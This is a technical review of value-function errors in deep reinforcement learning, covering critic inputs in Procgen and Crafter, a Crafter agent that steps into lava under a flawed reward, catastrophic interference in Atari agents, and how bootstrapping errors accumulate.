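Most of the gain on unseen levels came with DAAC. Hiding the order of frames added only 1.4 points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 6 between training runs. The gain also varied between games. The score on unseen levels rose from 5.2 with PPO to 23.3 with IDAAC in Plunder, but from 5.9 to 6.8 with either DAAC or IDAAC in Ninja.

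Hiding the time from the policy would hurt when the best action depends on the time, as in Hopper with a time limit. Raileanu and Fergus expect the largest gains in games where the agent sees only part of the level, has a goal to reach, and plays levels of different lengths.

Later work supports separate networks more clearly than it supports predicting the advantage. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much information the features of PPO agents contain about which level is being played. Compared with a shared network's features, a separate policy network's contained 20% less of this information and a separate critic's contained 35% more. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line. The value depends on how many parts are left, but the right action depends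 only on the part in front of the agent.

Garcin and colleagues found that separating the policy and value networks alone improved PPO's scores on both training and unseen levels, and that adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference. Raileanu and Fergus had argued that separate networks alone would learn poorly and that the policy network needed the advantage as an extra learning signal.

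### How a blended value affects learning

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, give an example of how a blended value can do harm. Two levels share one state. In the easy level, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0.9; in the hard level, they earn 0.2 and 0. A critic that cannot tell the levels apart learns to predict about 0.6. The wrong action in the easy level then looks 0.3 better than expected, and the right action in the hard level looks 0.4 worse. The average update still favours the right action, but many individual updates push the policy the wrong way and slow learning.

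The same problem arises when states from different times in an episode look alike. In the example with a reward of 1 per step, the blended value makes almost any action look good early in the episode and bad near the end.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to give the level number to the critic but not the policy. On unseen Procgen levels, this raised the average score by 21.2% or 40.8%, depending on the design of the critic. In a walking task, a shared critic with five times as many weights did not produce the same improvement, so the original network's size was not the limit. Giving the level number to the policy as well made its scores collapse, even on the training levels.

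### Telling a correct trend from an error

A trend in value estimates over an episode is evidence of an error only if it differs from the trend in the true values. For example, the Crafter agent's estimates also fall late in an episode, but the fall alone does not show that they are wrong.

To measure the true values, an experimenter must decide whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, restoring a saved state must include restoring the step counter. Otherwise, a state with one step left would get another 1,000 steps, and its measured value would be 100 instead of 1. If the limit exists only for training, runs continued from a saved state should ignore it. For games with many levels, the comparison should also include unseen levels, because a critic that has memorised its training levels can be accurate on those levels and wrong on others.

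How the error changes over an episode can suggest its cause. In the example with steady rewards, an agent that isn't given the remaining time predicts values that are too low early in the episode and too high late in it, whereas the maximum in the Q-learning target tends to push predictions up at any time. If retraining with the remaining time as an extra input removes the pattern, the lack of that input probably caused it.

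If a DQN playing Breakout isn't given the time remaining, that is unlikely to explain errors in its value estimates in the middle of a game. Pardo and colleagues note that Atari's five-minute limit is so long that agents hardly ever reach it. Five minutes is 4,500 decisions, and the cut-off has almost no effect on values more than 500 decisions before it, and none when the agent is in a loop without rewards.

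## How can one test which features tell the value function that it is late?

An agent without a clock can still make different predictions early and late in an episode if something in its input changes. The score shown on the screen is one possible cue, but in Amidar, saliency maps were a poor guide to how much an agent relied on it. A more direct test is to change one feature of a state, keep the rest the same, and compare the network's predictions before and after. Naderi and colleagues ran this test in October 2026 on the critic of an agent that plays Crafter.

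### The game and the agent

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a survival game on a randomly generated map of 64 by 64 squares. The player gathers materials, builds tools, fights zombies and skeletons, and has to keep eating, drinking and sleeping. There are 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or eating a ripe plant, and each gives a reward of 1 only the first time it happens in an episode. Many depend on earlier ones. For example, the player needs a stone pickaxe to collect iron and an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. The player also gets a reward of −0.1 for each health point lost and 0.1 for each one regained, with a maximum health of nine. An episode ends when the player runs out of health or steps into lava, or after 10,000 steps.

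The agent played Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter from *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) that runs about 250 times faster than the original. It received 1,345 numbers describing the 7 by 9 squares around the player, the inventory, and the levels of health, food, water and energy. The agent had no memory, so its critic could use only the current state to predict the remaining reward.

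Naderi and colleagues trained the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO makes actions more likely if they turn out better than the critic predicted and less likely if they turn out worse, and it limits how much the policy changes in one update. Its critic learns the value of the agent's own policy, without taking the maximum over actions that pushes a DQN's estimates upwards, so the results may not carry over to DQNs.

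Training ran for 100 billion steps with a discount of 0.99. The researchers tested the network as it stood after 10 billion steps, when progress had begun to slow. With its weights frozen, the agent played 10,000 episodes, a total of 9.4 million steps. It earned most of the achievements in nearly every episode but collected a diamond in only 35% of episodes.

### The falling curve

In a plot of one episode, the critic's predictions started high, fell quickly as the agent collected achievements, and were near zero by about step 300, when the agent had almost everything except a diamond. They rose briefly when the agent found one at step 610.

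A correct value would follow a similar course. Suppose an agent earns 20 achievements at even intervals over the first 300 steps. With a discount of 0.99, the true value starts at 5.8, is still 4.8 at step 150, and drops almost to zero by step 300. At that point, a diamond 300 steps away adds only 0.05, even if the agent is certain to reach it. Naderi and colleagues did not compare the curve with the rewards that followed, so the low late predictions may well be right. An error of a few tenths would be larger than the diamond's value but hard to see on a curve that starts several points higher.

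### Swapping the inventories

The inventory was an obvious candidate for the cue because it fills up as the game goes on. As a first check, the researchers took a state with an empty inventory and added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe one after another, changing nothing else. The predicted value generally fell.

The main test exchanged the inventories of the states at 20% and 80% of each of the 10,000 episodes. This changed only the 12 inventory entries and left the terrain, the nearby creatures, and the levels of health, food, water and energy as they were. In 89.1% of the pairs, both states had a lower predicted value with the late inventory than with the early one. The two inventories were identical in 100 pairs, so exchanging them could not change the predicted values. Without those pairs, the figure is 90.0%.

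The result shows that the critic's predictions depend on the inventory, and in which direction. It does not show that the inventory is the main cue, as an invented example makes clear:

| | With early inventory | With late inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the state from early in the episode | 6 | 5 |
| Rest of the state from late in the episode | 1 | 0 |

This pair passes the test because the late inventory lowers the value in both rows. But swapping the inventory changes the prediction by only 1, while swapping everything else changes it by 5. If the inventory mattered more than everything else, the bottom left value would be higher than the top right one. Naderi and colleagues calculated all four predictions for every pair but report only how often the test succeeded, not how large the changes were.

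The 95% confidence interval for the main result, 88.5% to 89.7%, reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of episodes. All of the episodes came from a single training run, and another run might have produced a critic that relies on other cues.

### Is the inventory a misleading cue?

Unlike a score display, an inventory also affects what the agent can do. Swapping it is therefore an example of the "fat-hand" interventions that Atrey and colleagues warn about, which unintentionally change other relevant aspects of a situation along with the intended one. An agent that loses its pickaxes loses both a sign of progress and the ability to mine. This side effect strengthens the result, because losing the ability to mine should lower the agent's value, yet the predictions usually rose. The inventory's role as a sign of progress must have outweighed its usefulness.

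The inventory is also a good sign of progress. In Hafner's original code for the game, the player never loses a tool, so a stone pickaxe in the inventory proves that the agent has already earned the reward for making one. An agent with all three pickaxes, all three swords and a diamond must have unlocked 13 of the 22 achievements. The other nine, which include eating a plant, defeating a zombie and waking up after sleep, leave no lasting trace in the inventory.

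An accurate critic with the same input would therefore also predict a lower value for a late inventory. It would still be wrong about individual games, because its input doesn't show whether an agent with a full set of tools has already eaten a plant. It can at best predict an average over both cases, much as a critic without a clock must average over different amounts of time remaining.

Materials are a less reliable cue than tools because the player uses them up. A player with many stones has not necessarily unlocked more achievements than a player with one. If two states have the same tools and equal true values, but the critic predicts a lower value for the one with more stone, the critic has made an error. Swapping only the six tools, and then only the six materials, would show which group lowers the predictions.

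To measure the true value of an edited state, an experimenter would have to let the agent play on from it, after deciding whether to clear the game's hidden record of past achievements. If the experimenter removes the tools but keeps the record, the agent earns nothing for making them again. If the experimenter also clears the record, the agent can earn up to a dozen more rewards from the same state. The critic's input does not include the record, so its prediction is the same in both cases.

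### Expected orderings

Naderi and colleagues used the same approach to test whether the critic had learned particular rules of the game. They made several altered versions of a state, used the rules to decide in advance which should have the highest value, and counted how often the critic's predictions agreed. This tests claims that an experiment could refute, as Atrey and colleagues demand. The last column of the table gives the success rate if the predictions were ordered at random.

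| Test | States | Expected result | Success | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 3,483 | Highest value with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron | 6,567 | Highest value with both iron and a stone pickaxe | 87.7% | 25% |
| Plant | 1,883 | Higher value for a ripe plant than an unripe one | 99.3% | 50% |
| Water | 9,473 | Visible water adds most when health and water are low | 82.3% | 23% |
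| Food | 9,692 | A visible cow adds most when health and food are low | 83.2% | 23% |

The diamond test used the state just before the agent collected its first diamond in an episode. The researchers removed the iron pickaxe, replaced every visible diamond with stone, or did both. They left out 21 states in which the agent had enough materials to make a new pickaxe immediately. In 95.6% of the remaining states, the critic gave the highest value to the original state, which had both the diamond and the pickaxe.

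Unlike in the inventory swap, an extra tool raised the predicted value here. A critic would have failed this test if it predicted less for a fuller inventory, or if it predicted more whenever a diamond was visible, whether or not the agent could collect it.

A critic that added a fixed bonus for a diamond and another for an iron pickaxe would also rank the combination first every time, without having learned that one is useless without the other. To rule this out, the researchers could check whether the diamond raises the prediction more when the agent has the pickaxe than when it does not. They report this kind of comparison for water. In 98.5% of states, visible water raised the value of a low-health agent more when it was thirsty than when its water level was full.

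Orderings also don't measure the size of an error. In the plant test, the ripe plant raised the predicted value by 0.652 on average. Eating it gave an immediate reward of 1, so the gap should have been about 1 if the unripe plant was worthless. A smaller gap may be correct, since an unripe plant can ripen later, but even a gap of 0.01 would have passed the test.

### Why the agent steps into lava

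The agent ended 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes by stepping into lava. It did so in 78.0% of the episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64.2% of the others. Just before it stepped in, its health was full in 57.2% of cases, but at least one of food, water and energy was at two or below in 99.2%. The predicted value was negative in 71.8% of cases. Naderi and colleagues call such states "depressed", but a negative value only means that the critic predicts more losses than gains.

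Under this reward, ending the episode can be the better choice. Losing a health point costs 0.1 now, and regaining it earns 0.1 later, when the discount has made it worth less. In Hafner's code a healthy player needs 26 steps to regain a point, so the net result is

$$-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{26} = -0.023$$

A starving player loses a point every 16 steps. Measured from the first loss, dying of hunger from full health is worth

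$$-0.1\,(1 + 0.99^{16} + 0.99^{32} + \dots + 0.99^{128}) = -0.51$$

Naderi and colleagues state that lava ends the episode without any negative reward, so stepping into it is worth 0, which is better than either of these outcomes. A guaranteed diamond 300 steps away would add 0.05, barely enough to offset losing and regaining two health points. The discount contributes to the problem. Without it, losing and regaining a health point would have no net effect on the return, the diamond would be worth the full 1, and the agent would do better to stay alive and collect it.

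The original game does penalise death by lava. In Hafner's code, lava sets health to zero, and the reward is the change in health divided by ten. Stepping into lava at full health therefore gives a reward of −0.9, which is worse than starving. Hafner explains that dying needs no separate penalty because the reward already penalises lost health. That reasoning fails if lava ends the episode without reducing health. Matthews and colleagues list only creatures and world generation as differences between the two versions, so the missing penalty may be an oversight.

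The incentive also exists outside Crafter. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that theoretically ideal agents seek death if their rewards are negative and avoid it if their rewards are positive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the same tendency, which it calls "termination bias", in agents that learn from demonstrations.

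### A faulty reward or a faulty estimate?

Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for any death, including death in lava. It stopped ending its episodes in this way and became much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. Some of the improvement may come from a difference in learning rates. The first agent's learning rate was falling over 100 billion steps, so it was still at 90% of its initial value when the researchers tested the network at 10 billion. The second agent's fell to zero over its 10 billion steps, which often improves the final policy. The researchers also trained each agent only once.

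Changing the reward by adding a penalty changes the agent's behaviour, but this doesn't show that the first critic's estimates were right, because a penalty of 2 would deter the agent whether or not those estimates were too low.

Estimates that are too low could also have encouraged the behaviour. During training, PPO's policy learns from the difference between what happened and what the critic predicted, although it does not use the critic while playing. Suppose the true value of playing on is 0.2 but the critic predicts −0.2 for every state nearby. Stepping into lava gives 0, which is 0.2 better than predicted, so PPO makes it more likely. An ordinary step without reward leads to another state with a prediction of −0.2, so it looks about as good as predicted. Rewards further ahead do little to correct this directly, because with the study's settings the TD error from 20 steps later has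 less than 1% of the weight of the current one.

The negative predictions beside the lava are suspicious because, if the agent is certain to step in, no more rewards or losses can follow and the true value is exactly 0. But PPO chooses its actions at random according to their probabilities, so a negative prediction can still be correct if the agent was likely to do something else. The sample includes only the occasions when it did step in. Naderi and colleagues also don't report how often predictions were negative in other late states. If that share was also about 70%, the 71.8% figure would not be evidence of anything specific to lava.

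Two sets of runs from these saved states could distinguish between the explanations. In the first, the original agent would play on many times, and its average return would show whether its critic's predictions were too low. In the second, the agent trained with the penalty would take over and be scored with the original reward and discount. If its average return was above zero, the original agent gave up rewards it could have collected, and low estimates may be part of the reason. If even an agent trained to survive averaged below zero, stepping into lava was probably the better choice under the original reward, and the problem would be that reward.

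## Does learning one stage of a game spoil the estimates for another?

A neural network stores its predictions for every stage of a game in the same weights, so an update for one stage can change the predictions for another. When the change does serious damage, researchers call it catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. They have studied it since the 1980s in networks that lose the ability to perform earlier tasks as they learn new ones. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) found evidence that it also happens within a single game.

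*Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a small experiment with two separate rooms, each 20 by 20 squares. The best route runs from the top left to the bottom right in the first room and in the opposite direction in the second. The agent's input includes the room number, so it can tell the rooms apart. The researchers trained a DQN in the first room and moved it to the second a third of the way through training. Its performance in the first room then fell sharply, while a simpler agent that shared no features between the rooms performed as well in the first room as before.

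Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, describe the effect with gradients. Let $\delta_x$ and $\delta_y$ be the TD errors in two states, and let $\nabla V$ be the gradient of a prediction with respect to the weights. With fixed targets, a small update on state $x$ with step size $\alpha$ changes half the squared TD error in state $y$ by about

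$$-\alpha\,\delta_x\,\delta_y\,\nabla V(x)\cdot\nabla V(y)$$

The product of the gradients is large and positive if both predictions depend on the same weights in the same way. If both predictions are above their targets, lowering one also lowers the other, and both improve. If one is above its target and the other below, correcting the first makes the second worse. Early and late Breakout screens show the same paddle, ball and walls, so the predictions for them probably share many weights.

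### The Memento experiment

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed interference as a reason why agents' scores stop rising for long periods. It showed that because an agent's policy determines what data it collects, the agent may have to learn one thing at a time, even when learning several in parallel would be better.

Fedus and colleagues looked for such interference in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and rarely earns points. They trained a Rainbow agent with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent quickly reached a score of 6,600, then made no further progress in 200 million frames of training.

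The researchers then created a Memento agent with the same design as the original agent but its own weights, and started all of its episodes where the original had got stuck. It could therefore learn about later rooms without changing the original agent's predictions for earlier ones. The Memento agent reliably got past 6,600 points and reached a maximum of 14,500.

To repeat the experiment on the whole set of Atari games, they chose the starting point automatically:

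1. Take an episode from the trained agent's replay buffer.
2. Add up the rewards to get the score at each step.
3. Find the earliest step with the highest score.
4. Start every episode of the Memento agent from that state.

The Memento agent improved on the original in 75% of games with Rainbow and 74% with a plain DQN. The table compares the median gains with those from training the original Rainbow agent longer or giving it a larger network.

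| Change | Median gain in score |
|---|---|
| Memento agent, Rainbow, one starting state | 25.0% |
| Memento agent, DQN, one starting state | 17.0% |
| Memento agent, Rainbow, many starting states | 11.9% |
| Original Rainbow agent, trained for twice as long | 3.3% |
| Original Rainbow agent, doubled network capacity | 7.4% or none |

The last entry is uncertain because the paper's main text gives a gain of 7.4%, while a caption in the appendix says that doubling the capacity yielded no median improvement. Either figure is well below 25%. In Montezuma's Revenge, neither longer training nor a larger network reliably took the original agent past its plateau.

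The Memento agent's starting weights made little difference. Rainbow did slightly better with a copy of the original agent's weights, and the DQN did slightly better with random ones. The original agent's learning from the early game was therefore of limited use later on.

### Interference or a head start?

The Memento agent has an advantage unrelated to interference. It starts from the highest score of a stored episode, and its own score seems to include those points. Unless the game takes points away, any points it adds count as an improvement. For example, if the original agent typically scores 400 points in Breakout, a Memento agent that starts at 400 and scores 40 more is 10% better. The original agent might have done just as well with repeated attempts from the same screen.

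The agents with longer training or larger networks did not have this head start, because they began every game with zero points. A fairer control would freeze the original agent's weights, restart it from the Memento agent's starting state, and count the points it adds.

A late start can also be a disadvantage. In Private Eye, which has a countdown timer, the Memento agent scored slightly less than the original, according to an appendix caption, although the main text lists the game among the improvements. In other games, the agent sometimes started in a state it could not escape. Using many starting states probably reduced this problem, since a larger share of games improved. But the median gain fell by half, which suggests that part of the 25% came from practising a single situation.

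The Memento agent also gets far more practice on the later game. Suppose the original agent spends 5% of its frames beyond the plateau. Doubling its training from 200 to 400 million frames then adds only 10 million frames of late play, while the Memento agent trains only on late play. Fedus and colleagues note that the original agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond the plateau, but it may not have contained enough. They also report that the Memento agent matched the median gain from doubled training after only 5 million frames, but that gain was just 3.3%, so the head start alone could account for it.

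*MEMENTO*, a 2019 workshop abstract on the same project, describes an experiment that is harder to explain in these ways. The researchers trained an agent on all of Montezuma's Revenge with a separate value function for each range of scores, and it learned better than the usual agent. They then trained a single network of the original size to reproduce what the separate value functions had learned. A network of that size could therefore represent the better solution, even though ordinary training had not found it. This supports interference as the cause of the plateau, but only in one game.

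### Training on one segment and testing the others

Fedus and colleagues also measured interference directly. They split a game into segments, each containing all states with the same score, then trained a Rainbow agent on one segment and recorded how the TD error changed in each of the others. The target network was fixed during this training, so the targets could not change and any increase in the error came from the network's own predictions.

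| Game | Did the Memento agent progress? | Effect of training on one segment |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Not significantly | Errors fall in nearly all other segments |
| Q*bert | Not significantly | Errors mostly fall, but rise in the first segment |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Yes | Errors rise in all the other segments tested |
| Breakout | Yes | Errors often rise, especially in earlier segments |

The two experiments are consistent in all four games, which makes a head start alone a less likely explanation for the Memento results. Four games are a small sample, though, and the researchers picked them because the Memento agent had progressed in two and not in the other two.

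In Pong, the screen looks much the same at every score and the best way to play stays the same, so it makes sense that learning carries over. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first five segments correspond to milestones such as collecting a key and leaving the first room. The Breakout result is more surprising, because each broken brick starts a new segment, so neighbouring segments differ by only one brick.

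In Breakout, training on later segments also harmed predictions for earlier ones more than the reverse. This kind of interference would therefore put the larger errors early in the game. It could still keep an agent from reaching the later stages, because worse predictions early on can lead to mistakes.

Splitting a game by score also puts a loop that earns no rewards in the same segment as the useful play just before it, so an average over the segment could hide an error that affects only the loop.

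### How replay moves between stages

Drawing randomly from a replay buffer should reduce interference by mixing the stages of a game. Fedus and colleagues checked how well this worked by recording which of the first five segments of Montezuma's Revenge the training samples came from. At first, nearly all came from the first segment, because the agent had not yet discovered the others. Later, they came from all five, and after that almost entirely from the last. Once the agent had found every segment, the samples shifted back and forth between them.

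Rainbow's prioritised replay contributes to these swings because it draws transitions with large TD errors more often. Transitions from a newly discovered room have large errors, so they dominate training until the network has learned them. Prioritised replay also tends to undersample loops without rewards, where TD errors are small. Uniform sampling does not fully solve the problem, because if an agent wanders for a long time at the limit of what it knows, that stage fills a large part of the buffer.

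The recordings don't show how much damage the changing mixture does. Shen, Milani and colleagues isolated the effect of data order in small language models in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained models with reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, mathematics or programming problems and saved the successful answers. They then trained fresh copies of the models to imitate these answers, either in their original order or in random order.

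The researchers measured forgetting as how far a model's current success rate on each problem had fallen from its best so far. In all six combinations of model and subject, training in the original order caused more forgetting than training in random order. The largest difference was in programming, where the average loss was 12.4 percentage points in the original order and 4.3 in random order. The data were identical, so the order must have caused the difference. Mixing earlier successes into the ordered training reduced forgetting in all six cases.

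Forgetting did not always mean a worse result. The models trained in the original order reached higher peaks on individual problems, and in two of the six cases they finished with a higher average success rate. The experiment measured success rates on separate problems, so it supports the idea that shifting data cause forgetting but doesn't show that value estimates for late states get worse.

### Does a larger TD error mean a larger value error?

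The segment test shows that predictions moved away from their targets, but the targets may themselves be wrong. In the earlier loop without rewards, the prediction is 2.00 and the fixed target is 1.98. If training on another segment lowers the prediction to 1.50, the TD error grows 24-fold, from 0.02 to 0.48, and the test would count this as interference even though the value error falls from 2.0 to 1.5.

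The opposite case is more dangerous, because interference can create a value error that almost disappears from the training loss when the target network is next refreshed. Suppose all predictions for a late stage are correct until training on an early stage raises them by 1. While the targets are fixed, the TD error rises to 1, and the test detects the damage. At the next refresh, the target network copies the raised predictions, and every target that includes a later estimate rises by 0.99. The TD error drops to 0.01 through the cancellation that Fujimoto and colleagues described, but the value error is still 1.

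Liu and colleagues considered measuring how far each update moves the predictions from the true values. They chose the change in squared TD error instead, since reducing the TD error is the agent's own objective. This measure also takes little computation. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines a related quantity, churn, as the change in a network's output for inputs outside the training batch. Measuring churn requires no targets, but it doesn't show whether the predictions got better or worse.

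Some of the change in the estimates is useful. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, define forgetting by training a network on data generated from its own predictions. Such data contain nothing new, so any systematic change in the predictions means that the network has lost information. In a DQN learning to balance a pole on a cart, forgetting rose and fell with the TD loss. In separate regression experiments, the networks that learned fastest forgot a moderate amount, not the least. A value network has to replace its early estimates, which are mostly wrong, and a measure of forgetting alone doesn't distinguish this from losing correct ones.

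An experimenter could settle the question for a particular agent by using Monte Carlo runs to estimate the true values of states from every segment. They would then train a copy of the network on one segment at a time and measure how the value error changes in all the others. Keeping the policy fixed would keep the true values the same, so one set of runs would be enough for the whole comparison.

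### Too much generalisation or too little?

Interference requires an update in one state to affect others, but later work found that this effect is often weak in networks trained with TD learning. Bengio and colleagues updated networks on single states from three Atari games, including Seaquest, and measured the change in loss up to 30 steps before and after each state. When the networks learned to match the fixed predictions of a trained agent, the loss in nearby states also fell. With Q-learning, this drop was less than a tenth as large, and with some optimisers the loss rose slightly. The researchers concluded that Q-learning tends to memorise values separately, much like a table.

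Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They updated a DQN on one transition at a time and recorded how its predictions changed in many other states. At the start of training, an update typically shifted many predictions together. In games with frequent rewards, the network later updated states almost independently, but without rewards, updates continued to affect many states at once.

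This fits the strong interference in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, though the agent there also received rewards for unfamiliar states. It fits Breakout less well, because rewards are frequent there and Fedus and colleagues still found interference. The results may differ because Bengio and colleagues looked at single updates and nearby states, while the segment test looked at sustained training on one part of the game, during which small effects can add up. Bengio and colleagues refreshed their DQN's target network every 10,000 updates. If each update shifted a prediction in another stage by only 0.0001 in the same direction, the total shift over that interval would be 1.

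Weak generalisation can also cause errors in late states. If an update hardly affects neighbouring screens, the network has to learn each late screen from its own few samples. An agent could therefore have poor late estimates because training on other stages either spoils them or doesn't help them. The segment test can distinguish the two, since the TD error rises in the first case and barely changes in the second.

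The role of network size is also unclear. Liu and colleagues trained 360 agents with target networks on two simple control tasks. Agents with more interference also tended to lose more of their best performance, and both problems were worse in larger networks. In experiments by Bengio and colleagues, however, gradients were less aligned in larger networks, so an update had less effect, good or bad, on other states. Doubling the size of a network is therefore not a reliable way to remove interference, and the small gain from the larger Rainbow agent is not evidence against interference.

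The interference measure that Liu and colleagues used would probably miss worse value estimates in a late stage that is rarely reached. It averages the change in squared TD error over a sample of stored transitions and counts only a net increase as interference. If the squared error rises by 10 on 1% of the transitions and falls by 0.2 on the other 99%, the average falls by about 0.1, so the measured interference is zero.

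### Stages the agent has stopped visiting

In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning an early stage can destroy skills for a later one. They first trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge from Room 7 onwards, then had it learn the whole game from the first room. The agent needed about 20 million steps to master the earlier rooms before it could reach Room 7.

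During this time, the researchers regularly tested the agent by placing it in Room 7, and its success rate there dropped considerably. The rate began to recover once the agent reached the room by itself, but Wołczyk and colleagues report that it never returned to its original level. The rate stayed stable when they either kept training the agent to imitate its old actions in the later rooms or penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for its old behaviour.

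In this experiment, learning early stages harmed play in later ones, whereas in Breakout, learning late segments harmed early ones more than the reverse. This may be because the Breakout agent passed through the early stage in every game, while the agent in Montezuma's Revenge had no data from Room 7 for millions of steps. The tests measured success, not value estimates. The researchers applied their remedies only to the policy, so the critic's predictions for Room 7 may have deteriorated even where the agent's play did not.

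A similar loss can go unnoticed in much larger systems. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes training an agent to fix software bugs, with some tasks retired during training. Between training steps 350 and 500, the agent's average reward on retired tasks fell from roughly 0.95 to 0.85. The usual training statistic covered only the tasks still in use, so it could not show this decline. Part of the decline came from badly formatted or cut-off answers, which rose from 3 to 28 of 1,200 attempts on one set of retired tasks, so forgetting how to fix the bugs does not explain all of it.

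## Should errors be larger near the start of an episode or near its end?

Bootstrapping carries information about a reward backwards from the state where the agent earns it, so an agent should learn the values of its first states last, and errors should be larger there. But every episode passes through the first states and only some reach the late ones, so the agent has the least data about late states, which could make errors larger near the end instead.

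### Both effects on a chain of ten states

Suppose an agent starts in state 1, moves one state to the right at each step, and earns a reward of 1 on leaving state 10, which ends the episode. With a discount of 0.99, the true values rise from 0.91 in state 1 to 1 in state 10. All predictions start at 0, and each sweep of updates sets every prediction to its target, calculated from the previous sweep's predictions.

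In the first sweep, only state 10 has a target that contains a reward, so its prediction becomes 1. The second sweep sets state 9 to 0.99, the third sets state 8 to 0.98, and state 1 doesn't change until the tenth. After five sweeps, states 6 to 10 are exactly right, while states 1 to 5 still have predictions of 0, more than 0.9 too low. The training loss reflects little of this error. States 1 to 4 have a TD error of 0, because the prediction for the next state is also 0. Only state 5 has a target that differs from its prediction.

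Updating the states in order from 10 back to 1, and using each new prediction immediately, would carry information about the reward back to state 1 in one sweep. A DQN cannot do this because it computes all its targets from a frozen copy of the network until the next refresh. Unless the network generalises between neighbouring states, information about a reward moves back at most one step per refresh. With a refresh every 10,000 updates, a reward 100 steps away takes about a million updates to affect the first state's prediction.

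If each step also ends the episode with probability 0.2, then out of 1,000 episodes, all visit state 1, about 800 visit state 2, and only about 134 reach state 10. To measure the effect on accuracy, we replace the single reward with a random one at every step, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true value of every state is then 0, so any other prediction is an error. The last two columns of the table show the typical size of this error after the updates converge on the data from 1,000 episodes.

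| State | Sweeps until a reward at the end reaches it | Visits in 1,000 episodes | Error from the state's own rewards | Error including later states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 7 | 512 | 0.044 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 5 | 328 | 0.055 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 3 | 210 | 0.069 | 0.107 |
| 9 | 2 | 168 | 0.077 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 1 | 134 | 0.086 | 0.086 |

The error from a state's own rewards is 2.7 times as large in state 10 as in state 1. Every state except state 10, the last, also takes on part of the next state's error, so the total error peaks at state 8. When both effects are present, value error can be highest shortly before the end of an episode.

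### How errors build up over many bootstraps

Even after information about a reward has reached the first states, small errors in fitting the targets can add up. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) bounds the total error at $D\epsilon$ when a value depends on $D$ successive bootstraps that each add an error of at most $\epsilon$. In the chain without early endings, if every prediction settles 0.05 above its target, the value of state 10 is 0.05 too high and the value of state 1 is 0.48 too high. If the fitting errors are equally large but random in sign, they partly cancel, and the typical error in state 1 is about 0.15.

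*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measured this build-up in a task that works like a combination lock. The task has between 256 and 4,096 states in a line, and each state has two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the beginning. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal. The researchers trained DQNs on data that covered the states uniformly, so differences in coverage cannot explain the results.

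The error in the Q-values grew with distance from the end of the episode. A second DQN used 64-step returns, which add up 64 observed rewards before bootstrapping. Its Q-values were much more accurate than the ordinary DQN's, although the two had similar TD errors. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped the ordinary DQN little or not at all. However, the task had no discounting, and discounting normally shrinks an error as it passes back to earlier states. Park and colleagues measured error as the distance from the optimal Q-values, so an accurate prediction for a poor policy would count as an error.

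*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that estimate the distance between two states. Updating the short-distance estimates first, then building the longer ones from them, reduced the error over long distances. The benefit grew with task length.

Long returns would also help in the Breakout loop without rewards. With predictions of 2.0 throughout, a 64-step target is $0.99^{64} \times 2.0 = 1.05$, so the TD error is 0.95 instead of the 0.02 from a one-step target. But a long return includes the rewards from whatever the agent did at the time, so old transitions from a worse policy can make a good action look bad.

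*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) avoids this drawback by keeping one-step targets and adding penalties. Acting optimally now can't be worse on average than following some recorded actions first and acting optimally afterwards. If the recorded rewards plus a later prediction exceed an earlier prediction, the method therefore raises the earlier one or lowers the later one. On simulated robot tasks, it consistently beat both one-step and multi-step targets. It would not correct the Breakout loop, though. A later prediction of 2.0, once discounted, is always below an earlier prediction of 2.0, so no penalty applies.

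### DisCor and the problem of wrong targets

An agent that tries an overrated action discovers its mistake if the reward arrives immediately and the network learns from it directly. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this "corrective feedback" in *DisCor* and show that bootstrapping can remove it. If the target is wrong because the next state's value is wrong, visiting the current state more often only makes the network fit the wrong target more closely.

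Their example is a tree with seven states. The agent starts at the root, chooses left or right twice, and receives its reward at one of four leaves. It visits the root in every episode but each leaf only in some, so the leaf values are the slowest to improve. Until they do, the states above them bootstrap from wrong targets. The network also confuses some states with each other, so a bad update near the root can make a correct leaf value wrong. Updating the leaves first and then moving up the tree solves the task in a few rounds.

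DisCor tries to approximate the leaves-first order by giving more weight to transitions with reliable targets. A second network estimates how much error has accumulated in each Q-value:

$$\Delta_k(s,a) = |Q_k(s,a) - y| + \gamma\,\Delta_{k-1}(s',a')$$
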